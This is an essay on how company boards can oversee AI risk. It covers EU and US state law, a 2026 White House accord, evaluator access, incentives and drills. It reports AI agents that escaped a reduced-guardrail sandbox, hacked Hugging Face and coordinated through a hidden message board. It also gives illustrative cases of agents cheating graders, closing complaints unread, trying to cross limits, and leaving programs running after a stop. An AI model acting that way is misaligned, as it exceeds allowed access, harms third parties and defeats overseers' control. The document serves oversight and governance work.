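The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models (July 2025) contains the most detailed instructions on who should do what. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones. A developer that signs it agrees to divide four jobs among its people: overseeing how these risks are managed, owning the risks, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The code suggests giving oversight to a board committee and assurance to someone such as the head of internal audit. The developer should also provide enough staff, money and computing power for the work.

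The code suggests that the executive in charge of support and monitoring not be involved in core business activities that may create the risk, such as research and product development. OpenAI's head of safety also has research duties, but the company could follow the suggestion by giving the monitoring role to someone else. The code also allows other arrangements.

Developers don't have to sign the code, and Meta refused to. Signing is a way to show compliance with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for these models have applied since August 2025. A year later, the European Commission gained the power to fine developers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Under the code, developers should assess risks while still building a model. But the AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the Act may have covered GPT-5.6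 Sol in the July test but not the unreleased prototype.

California's SB 53 covers companies' internal activities more explicitly. It applies most fully to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework that describes their internal governance and how they manage catastrophic risk from their own use of their models, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must follow the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. They must also regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use.

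SB 53 requires large developers to let staff report certain dangers anonymously, and to share those reports and their responses with officers and directors at least every quarter. A director accused in a report doesn't receive it. This process bypasses managers who would prefer to keep a problem to themselves, but it works only if an employee recognises the danger and decides to report it.

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk limits all of these duties, because it covers only harm involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at Hugging Face seems to have been far below that level. It is also unclear whether a brief test of a model counts as "internal use". A developer could therefore comply with SB 53 and still send its directors nothing about most reduced-safeguard runs. If the developer's framework promises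 more than the minimum, however, the duty to follow the framework would cover those promises too.

New York's RAISE Act largely follows California's SB 53, because of amendments agreed when New York's governor signed it in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while SB 53 generally allows 15 days. To meet the shorter deadline, on-call staff need to know at once whom to tell.

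Illinois goes further by requiring safety audits, according to a review of state laws in the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). An audit is most useful to a board if it covers research runs as well as the developer's published promises. A board that waits until 2028 to ask what an auditor would want to see will have few records of tests from 2026 and 2027.

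Crowell & Moring also report that California has just enacted laws creating a process for validating AI auditors. These appear to be SB 813 and AB 1405. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. California laws normally take effect on the January 1 after the governor signs them. These two may eventually help a board choose an auditor, but they do not specify what the board should ask the auditor to examine.

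The phone company with the complaints agent does not train frontier models, so the developer duties in the table do not apply to it. Its directors still have their ordinary duties under company law. For a deployer like this, the most important legal risks probably come from consumer and privacy law, so its reports to the board should cover those risks.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new official term for AI. The idea for the accord began with Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who circulated a draft to other executives, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed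 his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and the chipmaker AMD attended the meeting with Trump but did not sign.

The companies agreed to put four layers of control in place:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behaviour during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats. They should also stop models from hacking or gaining unintended access to other systems.
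2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the whole arrangement and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The Accord covers training as well as released products and explicitly mentions hacking, with no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage. On these points it fits the July break-in better than SB 53 does. The fourth layer also calls for something that Google's and Meta's safety frameworks had barely addressed.

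But the Accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Zuckerberg called it a "good step forward" and a start the whole industry could agree on. Anthropic's Dario Amodei signed but was more cautious, saying that how to address the technology's "very real risks" was still under discussion.

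The main criticism is that the accord leaves too much open. The accord sets no single testing method or common auditor, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* explains. The companies are supposed to agree on standards at regular meetings. Two days after the signing, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about online content, published an open letter titled *Yes, AI Requires Independent Oversight, But We Have To Design It Right* (2026). The title is a fair summary of the problem, because having a committee and an auditor does not ensure that they examine much.

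The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. They agreed to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce a process for the internal controls by December 31. They also committed to having minimum standards for those controls by January 31, 2027, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance.

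The companies will hire auditors a month before the minimum standards are due, so an auditor may sign a contract before anyone knows what it is supposed to check. Management may also choose the auditor before the directors' committee has met, whereas the board's audit committee must choose the auditor of a listed American company's accounts. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies face no penalty for missing a date and have no deadline for completing an audit. The committees may therefore have little independent evidence to discuss when they meet in January.

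Some signatories already have a committee that could fill this role. Anthropic's consists of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee belongs to the nonprofit's board, while the Accord asks for a committee of the company's own directors. OpenAI could reasonably argue that a committee one step further from the business is more independent, provided it receives the same reports.

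The Accord may have some legal effect even though nobody can enforce it directly. American consumer law prohibits deceptive statements to customers, and regulators have often used it against companies that broke their published privacy promises. A developer that falsely told customers it had an independent auditor could face a similar case, though a phrase such as "will aim" would make that case harder to prove. A company that sells shares to the public could also be liable to investors if it misleads them about its controls.

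### Lawsuits, inquiries and federal action

The California attorney general's lawsuit over the Hugging Face attack targets OpenAI, not its directors personally, but it could help shareholders bring an oversight claim against the directors. If the state obtains internal records and they become public, shareholders might learn who knew about the earlier escapes, which is evidence that such claims usually lack.

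People who buy Anthropic shares in its public offering will not be able to bring an oversight claim about its 2026 hacking incidents, because Delaware generally requires a shareholder to have owned shares when the wrong happened. They could sue under securities law if the offering documents misled them about those incidents. Employees and investors who held shares at the time have a better chance of bringing an oversight claim, but they would still need to show bad faith.

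Crowell & Moring reports that plaintiffs have filed antitrust suits against AI companies, alleging that they coordinated to slow, or "pace", development. The firm thinks the Accord's regular meetings may raise similar concerns. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads Anthropic's share filing as accepting outside evaluators inside the company but making any slowdown depend on the whole industry. Directors should therefore have a lawyer review what their company shares at meetings like the Accord's. Comparing ways to test a sandbox carries much less legal risk for rivals than agreeing on when to release their next models.

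Reuters reported on September 30 that an official of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer and competition law, had confirmed an inquiry into Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. Such inquiries are mostly confidential and can end without a public finding, but they can also change how a board works. In 2019 the FTC settled a privacy case against Facebook, now Meta, for $5 billion and required the company to create an independent privacy committee of its board. The chief executive also had to certify compliance regularly, and false certification could bring penalties. For privacy, the order legally required much of what is voluntary under the Accord.

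FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson is also one of the four leaders of the task force now working with these companies on the Accord. Trump announced the task force, officially the Super Intelligence Force, on October 4, and it had adopted a charter by mid-October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due within 120 days of the announcement, or about February 1, 2027.

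Other federal measures are either voluntary or unfinished. An executive order in June asked developers to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before public release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). A prototype that never leaves the laboratory would not reach that stage. In October, Congress was considering the FRONTIER Act, which Crowell & Moring describe as including internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation. In 2025, a committee that advises the Securities and Exchange Commission recommended that listed companies disclose how their boards oversee AI. Such a rule would reach far more deployers than the Accord does, but it would only require companies to describe their oversight, not to improve it.

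## What boards should ask, and what counts as an answer

The law gives directors little guidance on what to ask about an AI system, so a board needs its own questions and some idea of what counts as an answer. A manager can describe a control accurately without knowing whether it works, so directors should ask for a document or a test result, and for the name of the person who checked it.

### Twelve questions

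The answers in these tables are invented. "Both" means that the question suits developers and deployers alike.

On objectives, the board needs to know who chose the goal and whether the system could reach it in a harmful way.

| Question | Evidence | Weak answer | Strong answer | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Who set this objective, and who can change it? | A specification with a named owner and a log of changes | "The product team owns it." | "The head of customer service. She last changed it on May 4, and here is the reason." | Both |
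| 2. How could the system meet the objective and still do harm? | A list of bad ways to succeed, with a trial of each | "The model is very well behaved." | "It could close complaints unread. It tried to in 3 of 200 trials, so the database now blocks that." | Both |
| 3. Where do the training rewards differ from the written objective? | A review of high-scoring attempts by someone outside the training team | "Training follows our published principles." | "Reviewers read 300 attempts and found 11 that cheated. We repaired four graders." | Developers |

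On benchmarks, a rising score is only a starting point.

| Question | Evidence | Weak answer | Strong answer | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4. What is the highest honest score, and is any target above it? | A count of tasks with a confirmed honest solution | "It's the industry's standard benchmark." | "We have confirmed 410 of the 500 tasks, or 82 percent. The target is 70." | Both |
| 5. How do you know the system earned its score? | Transcripts, and a check of real outcomes | "The score rose by 12 points." | "It rose by 12, but only by 5 once we count cheating as failure." | Both |
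| 6. What has changed since the last test? | A test record that lists the model version, tools and permissions | "It passed in March." | "The vendor changed the model in May. We repeated the tests and two failed." | Both |

The questions on forbidden paths deal with what happens when a system tries to take one.

| Question | Evidence | Weak answer | Strong answer | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7. What must the system never do, and what stops it? | A list of limits, each with its control and latest test | "We told it not to." | "The payment system rejects refunds above 100. Staff tried 50 last month and none went through." | Both |
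| 8. How often did it try to cross a limit, counting blocked attempts? | A log that agents cannot alter | "We had no incidents." | "It tried 31 times. We blocked 29, and here are the other two." | Both |
| 9. Who can stop it tonight, and how long did that take last time? | The record of an unannounced drill | "We have a kill switch." | "The night responder stopped it in 25 minutes, but one program ran for 45 more." | Both |

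Questions 11 and 12 matter mainly to developers. Question 10 also applies to deployers, whose staff may switch off a filter to fix a fault and forget to switch it back on.

| Question | Evidence | Weak answer | Strong answer | For |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10. Which guardrails are off today, who allowed it, and when does each permission end? | The exception records, compared with the actual settings | "Only the usual research ones." | "Seven, with names and dates. A search of the settings found an eighth, which we closed." | Both |
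| 11. What replaces each one, and could a single fault defeat every layer? | A test with one layer switched off | "We have defence in depth." | "The firewall held without the sandbox. Both used one password, so we changed it." | Developers |
| 12. Which tests did someone refuse or want to stop? | Refusals and written objections | "Everyone was comfortable." | "The safety group refused two. An engineer objected to a third, and we ran it with a shorter time limit." | Developers |

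Most strong answers contain some bad news, because people who test a control thoroughly usually find a fault in it. If none of the answers contain bad news, directors should ask how thoroughly the testers looked for faults.

A deployer should also ask its vendors questions 3, 5, 6 and 7. The phone company would want to know what kinds of cheating the developer found, how much notice customers get before the model changes, and which guardrails are on by default in the version it buys. A small customer may receive only a link to a public document, but it can still refuse to give the agent any permission that would be dangerous if the vendor were wrong.

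### Comparison with published questions

After the July incident, Bloch suggested questions for boards in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a note from the Australian law firm Allens. They fall under five headings: whether the company's incident plans cover attacks by AI agents, how the security of its test environments compares with that of its live systems, how it prevents agents from pursuing goals harmfully, whether it uses AI in its own defence, and whether it could use AI during an incident. Many of these questions treat the company as a possible victim, which the twelve questions do not, so a board could usefully add them.

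Bloch also advises companies to define each agent's purpose, objectives and permissions explicitly, but she does not suggest asking who defines them. She observes that OpenAI deliberately reduced its guardrails because the agents were in a sandbox, and warns against doing this without carefully examining the new risks. But she suggests that directors ask about the environment's security, not about who agreed to reduce the guardrails. A company could answer well by describing its firewalls, even if any engineer could switch off the classifiers.

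In its 2025 guide for companies of all kinds, the Institute of Directors wants boards to ask whether the company has an AI policy, whether the risk register includes AI, and whether the audit committee oversees AI systems. These questions are sensible for a company that is just starting with AI. In the institute's survey of nearly 700 directors and business leaders, a quarter were concerned that their organisation had no internal AI policy, strategy or data governance framework. But a board could answer yes to all three questions without knowing who chose an agent's goal or who approved an exception to the policy. The institute also asks how the company can measure success and failure, which is close to the questions on benchmarks above.

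### Why bad news doesn't reach the board

Directors get most of their information from the managers they oversee. A manager need not lie for this to cause trouble, since each person who passes on a problem decides how serious it is. Suppose four people stand between an engineer and the board, and each passes on 70 percent of the serious problems they hear about. The board will learn of:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.24, or about a quarter

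News of the agents' message board had not reached the OpenAI leaders who handled the response on July 5. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI was unaware of the attack on Hugging Face while it was happening, so in that case there was no news to pass on. Letting engineers report directly to directors would have helped with the message board, but only better monitoring could have revealed the attack.

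According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. OpenAI's directors could compare that figure with the number of incidents they heard about at the time.

### Information from people other than executives

Internal auditors already report to a committee of directors, but their independence depends on that committee having a say in hiring and dismissing the head of audit. For AI, their most useful job may be to compare the exception records with the safeguards that were actually switched off. They can check a random sample of tests rather than all of them. If one in ten reduced-safeguard tests lacked a valid approval, a sample of 30 would include at least one of those about 96 percent of the time. If only one in 100 lacked approval, that figure would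 fall to about 26 percent, so a clean sample does not rule out a rare but serious lapse.

The auditors may not know enough about AI to tell a good replacement control from a poor one, and may check only that someone filled in the form. They can borrow an engineer from a team that has no stake in the tests.

Directors should also talk to safety staff without executives in the room, as audit committees commonly do with a company's auditors. A director might ask what the staff left out of the written report, or which test worries them most. Staff may still be guarded, because an executive decides their pay. The committee can make it safer for them to speak openly by requiring its consent before anyone dismisses the head of safety.

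Other employees need a protected way to report concerns. California's SB 53 requires large developers to provide an anonymous channel for reporting certain dangers. The rules for talking to outsiders matter too, as a dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the company dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

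Outsiders can't tell who is right, and a company does have secrets to protect. But Balesni also wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and that fear would harm oversight even if the dismissals were justified. A board can have someone outside management review any dismissal of a person who recently raised a safety concern. It can also require a written rule on what staff may tell evaluators.

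### Shutdown drills

A drill tests whether people can stop an agent, as well as whether the software can. The company starts a harmless run, triggers a serious alert without warning the responders, and records what happens. An invented drill might go like this:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:10 a.m. | The monitor raises an alert |
| 2:21 | The responder opens it |
| 2:34 | The responder orders a stop |
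| 2:35 | The model stops producing anything for the run |
| 3:20 | Staff find and end the last program the agent had started |

A manager could truthfully report that this stop took one minute, 25 minutes or 70 minutes. The first figure measures the software, the second includes the responder's delay, and only the third covers everything the agent left running. The third is the figure that matters to a company under attack. The board should choose one definition and keep it.

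Some drills should take place at night or with a key person unavailable. Similarly, aircraft makers generally have to show that a full cabin can get out within 90 seconds using no more than half of the exits, without passengers knowing beforehand which exits will open. A deployer also has to practise doing the work without the agent. If the phone company has nobody to answer customers when its complaints agent is off, a supervisor will hesitate to switch it off.

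### What outside investigators could establish in six days

METR and Redwood Research's review of the July attack was unusually open for this industry. METR explains that three people worked at OpenAI for a total of six days in July and August. They had planned to stay two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice as gaps in the data became clear. They spoke with nine researchers in some depth and took no payment, though they used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

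The investigators agreed with OpenAI to investigate seven questions, mostly about what the agents did and why. OpenAI set the review period, June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the records they read came from July 7 or later. The scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training and the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. A director could not learn from the review whether the repairs worked or who had approved the test.

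The investigators also could not run the prototype behind most of the attack. OpenAI told them it had deactivated and encrypted the model, so its own researchers could not use it either. That was a reasonable safety measure, but it prevented anyone from rerunning the events under slightly different conditions to find the cause. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists such reruns among what METR says a thorough investigation needs, along with complete transcripts, staff interviews and a way to search the training data.

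A board that commissions a review should ask who chose the sample, because a company can omit something important by searching only for what it already knows about. In METR's review, the investigators had only about 285 transcripts for their first two visits, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third visit they received 1,196 more, with some overlap, chosen by a simpler search for agents that had used the message board. METR estimates that it ended up with a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the message board between July 7 and July 13. Some of the rest was lost when the agents' computing environments reset, and some transcripts seem to have ended early.

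The three investigators had far too much to read. About 1,300 transcripts over 18 working days comes to 72 per person per day, and many contained millions of tokens (a million tokens is roughly 750,000 words). They therefore left much of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack. One agent overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. METR saw no sign that the agents lied in their analysis, but is not confident that it would have caught them.

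OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published review. METR says that no important information was missing except where the text notes it. METR also acknowledges that its investigators knew a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their editing decisions. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but an evaluator that depends on developers for future access has an incentive to soften its criticism.

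OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* adds that the company brought in other advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and help identify improvements. Their work may cover some of what METR left out, but a firm that helped identify the improvements should not be the only one to check them.

### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer for months, instead of testing a finished model or arriving after an accident. Anthropic's Dario Amodei promised such evaluators on September 12, 2026. OpenAI's Sam Altman then promised the same, including "employee-like access", according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

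Anthropic has come closer to that so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors by October 15. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can require narrow redactions but cannot veto METR's findings on risks and incidents, and METR may publicly question a redaction. Other evaluators get weaker terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

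The first evaluator Anthropic named was the consultancy Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that the two companies already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the developer, a condition Accenture appears not to meet.

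OpenAI announced its programme on November 16 in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. ITPro reports that METR will look at alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), from Apollo Research, says six of the organisation's staff will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them.

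Apollo may explain publicly what it could not examine, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo has less freedom to report conversations with staff. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes terms under which Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If a researcher said that a manager had ignored a warning, but OpenAI declined to confirm this and no record of it existed, Apollo could report only that the company had declined.

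Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mowshowitz is glad the programme exists but says it does not meet Altman's promise. He seems right, since employees can ordinarily talk to colleagues without asking first.

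Even when a company gives an outside evaluator generous terms, readers still depend on what the company lets them see. In November METR published a separate study, which found that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had complete independence to reach its conclusions. He also acknowledged that Anthropic had "redacted a lot", which made the study harder for others to check.

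Directors can avoid much of this problem because they already owe the company confidentiality. METR's private report on the July attack included more than 100 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version. A board committee should get the private version of such reports directly from the evaluators and meet them without executives present. None of the four assignments at OpenAI, as the company has described them, covers who approves a dangerous test, and internal auditors would have to check that.

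### When a passed test expires

A test result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions that was tested. Suppose testers try 50 times to make the phone company's agent refund more than 100, and fail every time. In June an engineer gives the agent a tool for crediting customers' accounts as an apology for late repairs, but nobody sets a limit on credits. The agent could now give a customer a credit of 5,000 without breaking the refund rule, and it would still pass the old test.

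A new model can also invalidate an old result, even if nothing else has changed, because it may find a route that the old model missed. Some evidence lasts longer, such as an engineer's confirmation that a network connection is closed, because changing the model does not reopen the connection.

Small changes add up. If each one has a 5 percent chance of breaking some control, and the company makes 12 in a year, the chance that at least one breaks something is:

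1 − 0.95¹² = 0.46, or 46 percent

This assumes the changes are independent, and the 5 percent is only an illustration. Repeating every test after every change would be expensive, particularly for a deployer whose vendor updates its model often. The company could run a short set of tests on its most important limits after each change and the full set every quarter. Each passing result should have an expiry date and a list of changes that would invalidate it sooner.

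### A one-page quarterly report

This invented page is for the board committee of a developer. The last column contains limits that the directors set earlier.

| Measure | Last quarter | This quarter | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs in tests and training | 4,000 | 5,000 | None |
| Runs with live monitoring | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Serious alerts | 20 | 15 | None |
| Exceptions open on the last day | 9 | 14 | 15 |
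| Exceptions past their expiry | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Runs stopped after an alert | 8 | 6 | None |
| Median time to stop a run | 14 minutes | 9 minutes | 30 minutes |
| Longest time to stop a run | 27 minutes | 3 hours 10 minutes | 1 hour |
| Control tests out of date after a change | 1 of 40 | 12 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Safety concerns raised by staff | 5 | 0 | None |

| Overdue exception | What is off | Approver | Days overdue |
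|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | Hacking classifier for one unreleased model | Head of security | 2 |
| 44 | Live monitoring of long coding runs | Head of research | 19 |
| 47 | Block on messages between agents | Head of research | 12 |

A director should check how many runs the company monitored before an executive presents the fall in serious alerts from 20 to 15 on this page as an improvement. Last quarter the company monitored all 4,000 runs and had 5 serious alerts per 1,000. This quarter it monitored only 3,000 of 5,000 runs and again had 5 per 1,000 monitored runs. The agents behaved no better in the runs it monitored, and if the other 2,000 were similar, the company missed about 10 serious alerts.

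Exception 44 probably explains much of the gap in monitoring. Exception 47 makes the gap worse, because agents may have been exchanging messages in runs that nobody was monitoring. The head of research approved both exceptions, but approval should have come from someone outside the research team. If the company's software switched guardrails back on when exceptions expired, as it should, no exception could be overdue. The director should ask whether the software failed, somebody overrode it, or it was never built.

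The median time to stop a run improved, but the median doesn't show that one stop took more than three hours. The director should ask to hear about that stop from the responder who was on duty. Staff concerns fell from five to none, which could be good news, or people may have stopped using the reporting channel. Talking privately with two or three safety engineers would probably show which.

Management may have a good explanation for some of this. The long coding runs might have used simulated tools with no route to a real network, which would make the missing monitoring less dangerous. The committee should still require monitoring to be back on before the next run, and have internal auditors compare every exception with the actual settings within two weeks.

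The phone company could use a shorter page that lists complaints closed, complaints customers confirmed as solved, refunds blocked, changes the vendor made since the last test, and the time a supervisor needed to switch the agent off. If closures rose by 20 percent but confirmed solutions did not rise, a director with no technical knowledge could see what to ask next.

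## The incentives these arrangements create

In the fictional quarterly report, the head of research left two guardrails off for longer than the rules allowed. A manager can do this without bad motives. If bonuses depend on finished research and nobody's pay depends on the guardrails, the manager will keep putting off turning them back on.

### Bonuses and work that nobody measures

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed what happens when an employee splits their time between work the employer can measure and work it can't. Suppose a company pays an engineer a salary plus a bonus for each hour's worth of measured output, and the engineer finds both kinds of work equally tiring. Any bonus above zero then draws the engineer's time towards the measured work, because unmeasured work earns no bonus. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the best bonus may be zero, even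 when the employer can measure one task perfectly, because people on a flat salary will usually do some of both.

Launches and benchmark scores are easy to count. A safety review is hard to value because, when it works, nothing happens.

Suppose a review delays a launch at a cost to the company of 5, and cuts the chance of a loss of 1,000 from 3 percent to 1 percent. The expected loss falls from 30 to 10, so the company gains:

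20 − 5 = 15

The team that would have to wait gets a bonus of 1 for launching on time. If it does the review, it loses that bonus for certain and the 15 goes to the company, so the team will skip the review.

The obvious repair is a clawback, which takes money back from the team after an accident. But the review makes an accident only 2 percentage points less likely, so a penalty P outweighs the bonus only if:

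0.02 × P > 1, so P > 50

Few employees could pay back 50 times their bonus. The company may also wait a long time before it has any reason to seek repayment. A team that skips every review has a 74 percent chance of getting through ten launches without a loss, compared with 90 percent for a team that completes them all.

A cheaper option is to pause a team's deadline during a review, so that the wait doesn't count against the team. A team that is behind schedule may then request a review to gain time, so reviewers need to be able to refuse. Holmström and Milgrom suggest giving measurable and unmeasurable work to different people. That supports having a separate safety group paid salaries without bonuses, although researchers may then treat safety as somebody else's job.

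No one seems to have published a test of these ideas on AI teams, so the evidence comes from banks. Agarwal and Ben-David studied an American bank that moved some loan officers from a salary to pay based partly on the volume they lent. The officers made about 30 percent more loans, and defaults rose by more than a quarter. In an experiment with Indian loan officers, Cole, Kanz and Klapper (2015) found that rewarding good loans and penalising bad ones made the officers screen applications more carefully. Delaying the payment weakened the effect, which is a bad sign for AI safety, because a bank learns fairly soon which loans were bad, whereas a developer may never learn which break-in a review prevented.

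### What is public about executives' pay

Few companies link executives' pay to AI. *AI in Incentive Plans*, by the pay consultancy Pearl Meyer, reviewed about 2,500 company filings from 2026 and found 58 companies that did, or 2 percent. Most wanted to encourage adoption, efficiency or business results, though one life sciences company included governance. According to Equilar's *AI as a Performance Metric*, Juniper Networks gave winning "the AI opportunity" a 10 percent weight, and Ralph Lauren planned to replace its citizenship and sustainability measures with AI ones. A bonus for adoption gives an executive a reason to deploy agents before anyone has tested their limits.

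Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published any link between executives' pay and either safety results or particular releases. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, received $17.96 million for 2025, about three-quarters of it in share awards and options. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that the share awards vest (become his to keep) over time, and only if the registration for Anthropic's public offering takes effect. He therefore has a personal reason to complete the offering, which a bad safety disclosure could delay.

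A safety bonus would also be tiny compared with what he already owns. Financial Express' other *Anthropic IPO* article puts his holding at about 245 million shares in September 2026, including some options. At the end-of-2025 price of $17.66 each, they would be worth about $4.3 billion. If a tenth of his 2025 pay depended on a safety target, $1.8 million would be at stake, as much as he would gain or lose from a 0.04 percent move in the share price. The founders have pledged 80 percent of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. That weakens the selfish motive, but a donor may still want the price to rise in order to give more.

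Sam Altman holds no direct equity in OpenAI. His 2024 salary was $66,000, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026). In Dina (2026), *Sam Altman says the OpenAI share price will come second*, he is unworried by a possible drop in the price, saying "then it falls". But a court document listed his stakes in companies that have done business with OpenAI at more than $2 billion, according to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman held over $2 billion in stakes in OpenAI partner firms*. The largest was $1.7 billion in Helion, which is trying to build a fusion power plant. The faster OpenAI grows, the more electricity it will need, so Altman could profit from that growth without owning any OpenAI shares.

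Altman also proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, at more than six times its previous valuation. He told the court that he had recused himself from the companies' 2024 energy deal, and OpenAI's leaders say they support him. Recusal keeps him out of the vote, but staff still know what their chief executive wants. Mint's *Sam Altman's side hustles blur the line* explains that boards of listed companies typically bar large outside stakes and pay executives in shares instead. This would give Altman a direct interest in OpenAI's share price in place of his interest in its suppliers.

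The closest example of a large AI company tying pay to safety concerns cybersecurity. Microsoft announced in 2024, after serious breaches, that part of its senior executives' pay would depend on security. Satya Nadella, its chief executive, asked for a smaller cash bonus that year and got about half of what he would otherwise have received. His total pay still rose by more than 60 percent, to $79 million, because of his share awards.

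Another remedy is to make executives wait longer for their shares, so that they still own them when a hidden problem comes out. A&O Shearman's *Rogue Wave Or Shifting Current* (2026) reports that ISS, which advises shareholders on how to vote, now counts long vesting periods in a company's favour. Norway's sovereign wealth fund prefers long shareholding to performance targets, partly because boards often adjust the targets midway.

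Fahlenbrach and Stulz (2011) found that banks whose chief executives had incentives more closely aligned with shareholders' did no better in the 2008 crisis, and perhaps worse. Long vesting gives an executive a reason to hide a problem until the shares vest. The share price mostly reflects harm to the company itself, so a break-in that harms only others may hardly move it.

### How exceptions become routine

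The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 with a fault its engineers knew about. Rubber rings sealed the joints of the booster rockets, and under the original design, hot gas was not supposed to damage them at all. Engineers found damage after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. They investigated and judged it tolerable, and the shuttle flew again. As more damage appeared, they expanded what they considered acceptable and supported each step with tests and paperwork.

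On the night before the launch, engineers at the boosters' manufacturer advised against flying in unusually cold weather. NASA officials challenged the advice, the manufacturer's managers reversed it, and the seven crew members died. In her 1996 book, *The Challenger Launch Decision*, Vaughan calls the long process behind this the "normalization of deviance". She argues that the managers were following rules that had gradually come to allow the damage, and were not knowingly gambling with lives.

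NASA's formal exceptions had also become routine. In 1985, officials responsible for the boosters formally barred launches because of the seal problem, then waived the restriction for every flight that followed. The presidential commission on the accident found that NASA's most senior managers apparently did not know about the restriction.

The 24 shuttle flights that returned safely before Challenger were weak evidence that the risk was small, though each seemed to confirm it. If every flight had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there was still a 38 percent chance that all 24 would return. A developer that has switched off its monitors for 24 tests without trouble has equally weak evidence that the next such test is safe.

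Something like this may have happened at OpenAI. An employee said "related incidents have been happening for a while", according to Not For Private Gain. In May, staff had seen agents leave messages for one another and reach the internet, which might have made the June 27 activity look ordinary. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, so this is only a possible explanation.

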